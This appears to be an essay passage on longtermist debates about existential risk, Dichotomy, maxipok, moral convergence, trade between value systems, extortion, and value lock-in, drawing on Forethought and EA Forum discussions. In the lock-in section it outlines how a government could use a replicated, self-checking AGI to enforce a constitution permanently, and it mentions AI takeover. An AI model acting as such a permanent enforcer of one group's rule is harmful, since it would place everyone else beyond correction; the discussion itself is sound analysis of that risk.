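A commenter in *Discussion Thread*, part of an EA Forum debate about existential choices, asks whether a world that otherwise counts as extinct would stop counting if one small part of its AI system had moral value. Allowing a margin around zero deals with that case, but not with the commenter's other worry that people with different values may never agree on which worlds count as extinct.

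On a linear view, even a margin of 0.1 percentage points equals the value of about 20 million galaxies put to their best use. A common-sense utopia that stayed in the solar system would be worth far less than that, so if it became permanent before 2100, the definition would count it as a failure to survive. If it became permanent later, it would lower *L*, which MacAskill and Trammell cancel out. It would not lower *F* in either case, even though it is their best-known example of a wonderful future that wastes almost everything.

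Moving the line can change the ratio even when the possible futures and their probabilities stay the same. Suppose 20% of possible futures are worth nothing, 40% are worth 0.005 and 40% are worth 0.195. With the line at 0.001, *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, so the ratio is 36. With the line at 0.01, the futures worth 0.005 also count as catastrophes, so *S* falls to 0.4, *F* rises to 0.195, and the ratio drops below 3. Yet an action that shifted one percentage point of probability from the futures worth 0.005 to those worth 0.195 would gain 0.0019 wherever the line was.

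## Whether misuse would correct itself or become permanent

Temporary misuse is a kind of delay. By Ord's figures, a civilization that leaves its galaxies idle for a million years before correcting its mistake loses about 0.02% of what it could have reached. A civilization that settles them on time but wastes them for a million years loses little more, as long as the waste doesn't use up much of the fuel. Only permanent misuse can do as much harm as extinction, because it may waste nearly everything. *F*, the expected value of the future given survival, therefore depends heavily on whether survivors find and fix their errors.

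Suppose that every surviving civilization either corrects itself and ends up near 1 on the scale, or fails to and stays near 0. *F* is then the chance of correction. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising *F* to 1 gains 36 times as much as removing all risk to survival when *F* starts at 0.1, 4 times as much when it starts at 0.5, and less than half as much when it starts at 0.9. People who expect correction should therefore concentrate on survival, while those who expect errors to last should treat misuse as a separate problem. Later events might also erase whatever anyone does about misuse now, in which case *F* could be low and nobody alive today could raise it.

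### Whether people would come to agree

People can sometimes hit a narrow target easily because they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether people would likewise aim for a near-best future and reach it. Most of those with power would have to agree about what makes a future good, be right about it, and act on it. They would also need the unusual motive of wanting to do whatever is best, even if it turns out to be something they don't now care about. Someone devoted to fighting poverty may lack that motive, and might carry on unchanged after learning that another cause was better. Even so, a surprising number of the essay's early readers thought that a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a near-best future.

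Today's moral agreement is weak evidence for such optimism. Almost everyone wants people to be healthy and free, but health and freedom are useful for nearly any goal, and the agreement may end once people have plenty of both and must decide what to do with them. Some of the agreement also comes from conformity. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who are close together only because each has gone just ten metres from the same spot. If reflection is partly a random walk, the typical distance between two people grows with the square root of the number of steps, so reflecting 10,000 times as long would leave them 100 times as far apart.

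Past moral progress isn't a much better guide. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved by our standards, but the same history produced those standards. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to defeat their rivals, because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that trade with one another benefit from having similar ones. These causes may not continue once machines do all the work. Mistreated people also won many of the gains themselves, through protests and strikes. Chickens and people who never come to exist can't protest or strike, and a company could design digital workers that never complain.

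Very capable AI advisers would settle some disputes, since people often disagree about facts or make mistakes they would admit if someone pointed them out. Forethought expects that each person could run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each covering millions of years. But people who start with different views might still reach different conclusions, and they might not like the conclusions they reach. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, then ask how to put it into practice. Few people would cancel their partner's birthday present because they suspected that, after ages of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger.

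Wealth offers a more precise argument for optimism. Suppose that someone with wealth *W* spends *x* on themselves and *y* on moral aims, and that their satisfaction is

$$U = a\ln x + b\,y, \qquad x + y = W.$$

Each extra dollar people spend on themselves adds *a*/*x*, which shrinks as *x* grows, while each dollar they spend on moral aims always adds *b*. Once they have spent *a*/*b* on themselves, they spend the rest on moral aims. If *a*/*b* is $10 million, a person with $1 million gives nothing and a person with $1 trillion gives 99.999%. Even people with weak moral motives might therefore devote nearly all of a galaxy to moral aims.

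This argument has two problems. Some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live twice as long or to collect galaxies. And a moral aim can be mistaken, so people might spend the money on endless temples to their god. Present-day billionaires' giving isn't encouraging either. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

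Forethought's main argument against convergence applies whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, careful reasoning might lead everyone to believe them, but the truths could be so strange or demanding that people wouldn't act on them. If believing a moral truth always motivates people to act on it, those who like their lives as they are could avoid learning it. If there are no objective moral truths, people would converge only if they were extremely alike. Two people who both decide that only pleasure matters must still agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast number of possible experiences are best. If there were 20 such questions and a 90% chance of agreement on each, the two would agree on all of them only 12% of the time.

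A commenter on Forethought's work replies that people who want to do whatever is best should end up with the same spread of moral opinion. The argument relies on a result from probability theory that rational people who start with the same assumptions and pool everything they know can't go on disagreeing. The result is sound, but the argument requires shared starting assumptions, which Forethought doubts, and a desire to do whatever is best, which few people have today.

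Complete agreement therefore looks unlikely. How much this matters depends on how many ways of using cosmic resources would achieve most of the possible value. If ordinary good lives are 60% as valuable as the best use of the same resources, people could achieve that 60% by agreeing only to settle space and fill it with good lives, even if they still disagreed about the rest.

### Whether a minority could buy a good future

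People with different values may be able to trade instead. Suppose most people have everything they want in one galaxy, while a small minority hold a linear view. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the rest. Both sides would get nearly all they could hope for, since the minority would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion. Forethought thinks bargains like this are the most likely route to a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. For these bargains to work, some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, must hold the right view and want to spend most of their resources on it. They must also be able to make deals that others will keep.

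Many differences between groups could make trade worthwhile, such as how close to home they want resources and how soon they want them. Some uses can also satisfy two views at once, as when hedonists and people who prize wisdom create a society that is both blissful and wise. AI systems could find such deals with little effort and enforce them.

But trade does little for people who all want as many galaxies as possible. Forethought gives the example of two people who worship rival gods. They agree that worship matters most, but no act of worship serves both gods, so each could gain more by trading with an environmentalist. If the correct view is linear in this way, the outcome depends mostly on how much its supporters own to begin with.

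Forethought guesses that if one person in *N* is altruistic, altruists will make up about ten in *N* of the people whose wants are roughly linear. Even if we generously assume that all altruists hold the right view, everyone is equally rich, and people with modest wants sell nearly all their galaxies to those with linear ones, altruists would control only 1% of the galaxies if one person in a thousand were altruistic. The future would then score about 0.01. For it to be mostly great, more than one person in twenty would have to be altruistic in this sense.

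Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or not. Let a share *e* of all resources go to carrying out threats, and let each unit used that way be *k* times as bad as the best use is good. Even if everything else goes to the best use, the value of the future is

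$$V = (1-e) - k\,e,$$

which falls to zero when *e* = 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 1, threats must consume half of all resources to cancel the good. If *k* is 100, about 1% is enough. Extortion can do harm even if nobody carries out a threat, because people with good values are probably less willing to make threats and so lose resources to those who do.

The next table gives Forethought's judgements about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future. These judgements depend on how value behaves and on whether people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

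| If the correct view is | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, totalling goods and bads jointly, with bads not weighing heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, totalling jointly, with bads weighing heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, totalling goods and bads separately | Unlikely, and possibly worse than extinction | Likely |
| Linear, with bads not weighing heavily | Uncertain | Uncertain |
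| Linear, with bads weighing heavily | Unlikely | Uncertain |

Preventing threats helps on several views, but Forethought isn't sure that a legal system able to prevent them would be stable or acceptable to everyone. There is little public research on the subject, partly because studying threats can make them more likely.

Trade can also fail in less obvious ways. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will hold the right view. A majority could ban something that only a minority values, even though the majority would lose almost nothing by allowing it. Timing also matters. People bargaining today might give up their claim to distant galaxies in exchange for a comfortable life. Once they are comfortable, they may want more galaxies instead, and they will be much harder to satisfy.

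Forethought doubts that self-interest would be enough to produce a good future, even though people pursuing their own interests have made the world much richer without intending to. The best experiences may be possible only for minds very unlike ours, so a person might have to stop being a person to have them, as they would to know what it is like to be a bat. And selfish people have no reason to create additional happy people who wouldn't benefit them.

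Pessimism about whether others will ever share one's values isn't enough to justify seeking power for oneself. Forethought illustrates why with invented numbers. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who multiplied it a hundredfold might raise the value of the future by a millionth of what it would be if they controlled everything. Suppose instead that a fair share of humans, aliens and AI systems would converge under good conditions. If *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, raising *S* by one part in 100,000 would do about as much good, and Forethought thinks a dedicated person could do better than that. The argument relies on this last guess.

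### Futures between the extremes

Bostrom expected survivors to correct themselves, suggesting that many civilizations that start out good enough would move towards the best path over time. Survival without catastrophe would then lead to something near the best, and people would need to do little more than maximize the chance of survival, as maxipok recommends. MacAskill and Guive Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the underlying assumption that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best, and that nothing people do can create many in between.

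In *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi argue against Dichotomy, the view that possible futures are either very good or very bad, with few in between. Bostrom suggests that a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would keep improving until it achieved 90%. MacAskill and Assadi question whether this would happen under an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or arrange never to hear the arguments. A low upper limit on value could also support Dichotomy, but not if bad futures can get worse without limit, because their values would then be spread over a wide range.

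Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources is over a thousand times better than nearly all the others, since a civilization would then either find that use or achieve almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the best use should be compared with the likely uses rather than all possible ones, because almost all possible arrangements of matter fail to make a car, yet General Motors makes cars. The evidence on this comparison is mixed. Sensations such as brightness and loudness grow with the logarithm of the stimulus, and some studies find the same for pleasure, which suggests that experiences don't vary enormously in value. Yet some kinds of experience may be far better than others. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by years of neutral ones. Three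 days is under a thousandth of ten years, so someone who prefers the ten good years probably doesn't think that the best experience is a thousand times better. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, since people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience.

Their more general objection is that different groups may divide up the resources. If a share *s* goes to people who use it in the best way and the rest achieves almost nothing, the future is worth about *s*, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Raising *s* by one percentage point then adds about 0.01 to the future's value, even if it doesn't prevent a catastrophe. With *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1, that is worth as much in expectation as raising the chance of survival by eight percentage points.

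The commenter who cited agreement theorems thinks division could instead support Dichotomy. With very many groups, good and bad ones average out, so nearly all surviving futures have about the same value. For example, if each group has an independent 10% chance of using its share well, the standard deviation of the total is 15 percentage points with four groups but only 0.3 with 10,000. The main uncertainty would then be survival. But Dichotomy also requires that nothing can move the upper cluster, whereas a change that affects every group could move it. If better institutions raised each group's chance from 10% to 11%, the value of nearly every surviving future would rise by a tenth.

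MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument against Dichotomy is based on uncertainty. Someone who is unsure whether futures are sharply divided or evenly spread should average the two pictures, and the average isn't sharply divided. They admit that this is too simple, because if the best futures would be far better on the theories that imply Dichotomy, those theories should have more influence on the average. This might be true of the theory that the best use is a thousand times better than the rest. But a rival theory could put the ratio at 100,000, and another at ten billion. If each theory's ratio is at least 100 times the previous one, and its probability falls by less than a factor of 100, each contributes more to the average than the one before, and the average has no limit. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that this way of averaging gives too much weight to extreme theories. That is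 a fair reason to doubt this defense of Dichotomy, but it doesn't show how to average instead.

A commenter on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the same argument, objects that Maxipok is a heuristic and so can't be true or false. It should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules that people might follow. On this view, a few cases where it goes wrong, such as the world government that prevents extinction but makes the future 5% worse, don't show that it does badly overall. The commenter also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes for the worse might leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise possible, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes anyway.

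The reply is partly right. MacAskill and Assadi do target a strong version of the rule, on which any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at preventing catastrophe. They replace it with advice to work on "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They don't show that people who follow this advice would do better than people who follow maxipok. Another commenter thinks they might do worse, because rival governments would find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values to make permanent. But if *F* is about 0.1, people who follow a rule of stopping once catastrophe is unlikely would miss most of what they could gain.

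### How an early mistake could last

Lock-in is the fixing of values, institutions or shares of resources for an extremely long time. None of these has stayed fixed for that long, but MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this is poor evidence about the future, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot. Rulers have failed to achieve lock-in because they died, their successors wanted different things, and rivals or inventions disrupted their plans. Advanced technology could remove each of these obstacles.

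Following an argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, MacAskill describes how a government could make a constitution permanent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI control of the state, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
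3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

The last step would be like bringing back the authors of the US Constitution whenever judges disagreed about what it meant.

Rulers might also stop dying. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. Whoever designs new minds could make them approve of the regime, and would then need no secret police. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. Some moral progress may come from young people growing up to disagree with their parents, and that would stop if parents could choose their children's values. Believers might edit their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith.

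Settling space could make the first division of resources permanent. MacAskill thinks that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to cross light years and hit a distant target, while defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, whoever holds a star system first can keep it for as long as it lasts. A finders-keepers rule would then entrench the groups that were most powerful at the time of settlement, and an auction would entrench the richest. Owners could still trade, but the final division would depend heavily on the first. All this could happen soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress, because sending small probes to every star in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy might take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

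Lock-in could also begin before anyone has the means to make it permanent. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to become secure for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 27 such periods, the government would have lasted over a billion years. The outcome depends heavily on how reliable each step is. If the government has a 99% chance of securing each period, it has a 76% chance of securing all 27. At 90%, its chance is about 6%.

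MacAskill's personal estimate is that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes still differ, will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of this fall will come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. In Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum, MacAskill says that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He puts the chance of passing a point of no return towards the end of all intelligent life from Earth at very roughly 1–5%. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen's first reaction is that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he says he hasn't thought about it much.

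### Whether early choices wash out

If later events cancel the effects of present choices, there is little point in trying to prevent misuse early. Barnett, who supports faster AI mainly for the sake of people alive today, raises this objection. Safety research might change the values of whoever settles space without changing whether anyone does. He argues that nobody has shown such a change would last, so the short-term benefits of safety research should be weighed against those of faster AI.

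Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds two simple models around the idea that a predictable difference is harder to make the further ahead it lies. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the rate at which influence fades. If an effect has a constant chance *r* of disappearing each year, and the future lasts *T* years, the effect lasts on average for

$$\frac{1-e^{-rT}}{r}\ \text{years}.$$

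If *r* is one in a thousand and *T* is a billion years, the effect lasts 1,000 years on average, or a millionth of the future. If *r* is one in a billion, it lasts 632 million years on average. Someone who gives the slow rate a 1% chance and the fast rate 99% should still expect the effect to last about 6 million years, almost entirely because of the slow rate. So Barnett would need to be nearly certain that influence fades quickly for the long-term effects to be negligible.

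That calculation helps only someone who can tell which choices would make the future better. For example, giving more countries a share in space might protect minority views and lead to trade, or it might give galaxies to governments that use them badly. A choice can have permanent effects and still have an expected value close to zero, because nobody knows whether those effects will be good or bad.

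Forethought replies that the sceptics' argument would also undermine priorities that many of them share. An AI takeover would probably leave a growing AI civilization behind, so anyone who thinks it would be bad for the distant future must believe they can compare civilizations. Even human extinction might only change who settles our region of space. MacAskill's rough odds for a successor species on Earth and for aliens imply only about a one-in-four chance that the region would stay empty. If the replacements would do as well as we would, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than it seems.

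This argument is a good answer to people who fear AI takeover but dismiss other attempts to improve the future. It doesn't work against Barnett, who already accepts that a takeover would matter mainly for the people it killed. MacAskill and Assadi make a similar point about rules of thumb, arguing that if only the end of civilization has permanent effects, people should try to keep some civilization going, which would no longer include most AI safety work.

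A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* argues that star systems are too far apart to stay in regular contact, so a culture that spread across many of them would change in different directions. Identical AI systems could slow this down by enforcing the same rules everywhere. But another commenter doubts that these systems would stay identical, because new evidence can change an AI system's plans and the concepts used to express its goals.

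This weakens the argument from space settlement in particular, because strong defences can preserve borders without preserving the values of those who live behind them. If those values change at random, a good owner today may not use a galaxy well in a million years, and the first division of galaxies loses most of its predictable effect. For early allocation to make misuse permanent, there must therefore also be lasting rulers, fixed laws or designed successors. Random change doesn't support the hope that misuse would correct itself either, since it is as likely to ruin a good society as to improve a bad one.

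### Taking time to think

One way to avoid permanent mistakes is to delay permanent decisions. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's 2022 proposal for a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe, then spend many centuries working out what a flourishing society would look like before taking irreversible steps.

At the cosmic rate, a thousand years of reflection would lose one part in 5 million of the reachable galaxies. If *F* were 0.1, reflection would only have to raise it to 0.10000002 to be worthwhile. The risk of catastrophe during the wait matters far more. If that risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, a civilization has a 9.5% chance of being destroyed within a thousand years, so reflection would have to raise *F* to about 0.11. That is still a modest improvement, and MacAskill's proposal assumes humanity is already safe.

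People might not have to delay expansion to have time for reflection. MacAskill notes that probes could build radio telescopes on arrival and receive further instructions. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light takes about 1.01 billion years to cover a billion light years. Ignoring the expansion of space, a radio message sent 10 million years after the probe would arrive at about the same time. People could therefore claim distant galaxies first and decide what to do with them much later. This works only if the probes follow later instructions and no rival has sent probes with different ones, so people would need to agree on the rules before the first launch.

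Forethought's practical suggestions mostly aim to keep such agreements open to revision. They include delaying widespread settlement and restricting attempts to grab resources beyond Earth. MacAskill and Assadi also propose an explicitly temporary ban on claiming those resources, and clauses that would make major treaties on space and digital rights expire unless governments renewed them. If the first division of galaxies could last for billions of years, spending a few decades on fair rules would be a short delay by comparison.

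But time alone doesn't improve anyone's values. People who reflect for longer may come to disagree more, and many won't reflect at all. Those who already have the power to decide may spend the time securing it. MacAskill points to a long record of people in power suppressing opponents to entrench themselves, from a medieval crusade against heretics to Stalin's purges. A pause enforced by one strong authority could itself become a permanent mistake if that authority never gave up control.

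The value of a pause depends on what people do during it and who is in charge. Open debate and widely shared power would help more than a longer wait under one ruler, because they make it more likely that someone with the right view takes part and can bargain with the others. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks that, apart from survival, almost everything depends on whether humanity organizes a thorough process of reflection and what share of resources is used according to its conclusions. If so, choosing the process and deciding who will be bound by it may be more urgent than deciding how long the pause should last.

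### Whether more effort would help

Participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (17 to 23 March 2025) debated whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to increase the value of futures in which we survive. "On the margin" referred to where the next capable person or donation would do the most good.

MacAskill begins his case in Tremlett's symposium by arguing that misuse of cosmic resources is more neglected than extinction. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million when it decides on safety measures. With about 340 million people, Americans should therefore be willing to pay over $3 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. MacAskill says only that the figure is over $1 trillion. He doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he thinks people would mobilize as the dangers became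 clearer. In contrast, hardly anybody wants to spend money to ensure that distant galaxies are put to their best use, and he doesn't expect that to change.

Tremlett and another participant doubt that the $10 million figure can support this. Officials use it to choose between modest safety measures, and governments spend far more or far less per life depending on the circumstances. That objection weakens the trillion-dollar estimate more than the comparison, because nearly everyone has a personal reason to avoid dying in a catastrophe, while almost no one has a personal reason to care about other galaxies.

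The philanthropic adviser Tyler John gives a different reason to doubt that the field is neglected. He describes attempts to change the long-term future as bids for power by people with particular values, a view he admits is cynical. Powerful people are always competing for power, so anyone who tries to redistribute it now will meet opposition. But very few of them care who has power in the distant future, so John favours changes that take effect late enough to avoid today's power struggles.

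MacAskill accepts that tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring, is the weakest point in the case for working on better futures, but in the symposium he gives several reasons for hope. Causes usually differ less in tractability than in importance or neglect. When hardly anyone has worked on a problem, nobody can be confident that it is hopeless, so it is worth some effort to find out. The field also contains many separate problems, which are unlikely to all be intractable. He gives most weight to his experience with AI takeover. A decade earlier, he had been very sceptical that anyone could do much about it, but by 2025 dozens of organizations were working on it.

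The example of AI safety is encouraging but selective, because people remember the speculative fields that grew and forget the ones that came to nothing. A field can also attract money and talent without solving its problem. Researchers can test a safety method on existing AI systems, but nobody can check whether a rule for sharing out galaxies worked well over a million years. The most convincing argument is for spending something to find out, though it supports research on better futures more than a large shift of resources towards them.

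Voters in the debate week's *Discussion Thread* often made the same distinction. Several thought that improving the future was more important than preventing extinction but much harder. One was uneasy about shaping the future at all, because people a century ago would have approved of plans that now seem bad, whereas extinction is bad under most moral views. Others replied that almost every political movement already tries to steer society, so trying to shape the future is less unusual than its supporters think. Some expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness, so they saw little good in prolonging it.

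Part of the disagreement came from the wording. "Our" referred to all intelligent life from Earth, so a future in which AI systems killed every human and carried on might not count as extinction. MacAskill pointed out that most work on AI safety would then be about improving futures in which "we" survive. One voter ignored the definition because it was so far from common sense. The votes therefore measured several different opinions, and a simple majority would be weak evidence of which kind of work is better.

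The forum user jackva questioned the point of the exercise because few projects clearly belong to one side or the other. A symposium participant had similar trouble saying what they would do differently if one side won. A slower and wiser transition to advanced AI, for example, reduces the risk of extinction, but also of dictatorship and the abuse of digital minds. The clearest differences were that work on asteroids and supervolcanoes would become less attractive, and work on the rights of digital minds more attractive, if improving the future mattered more.
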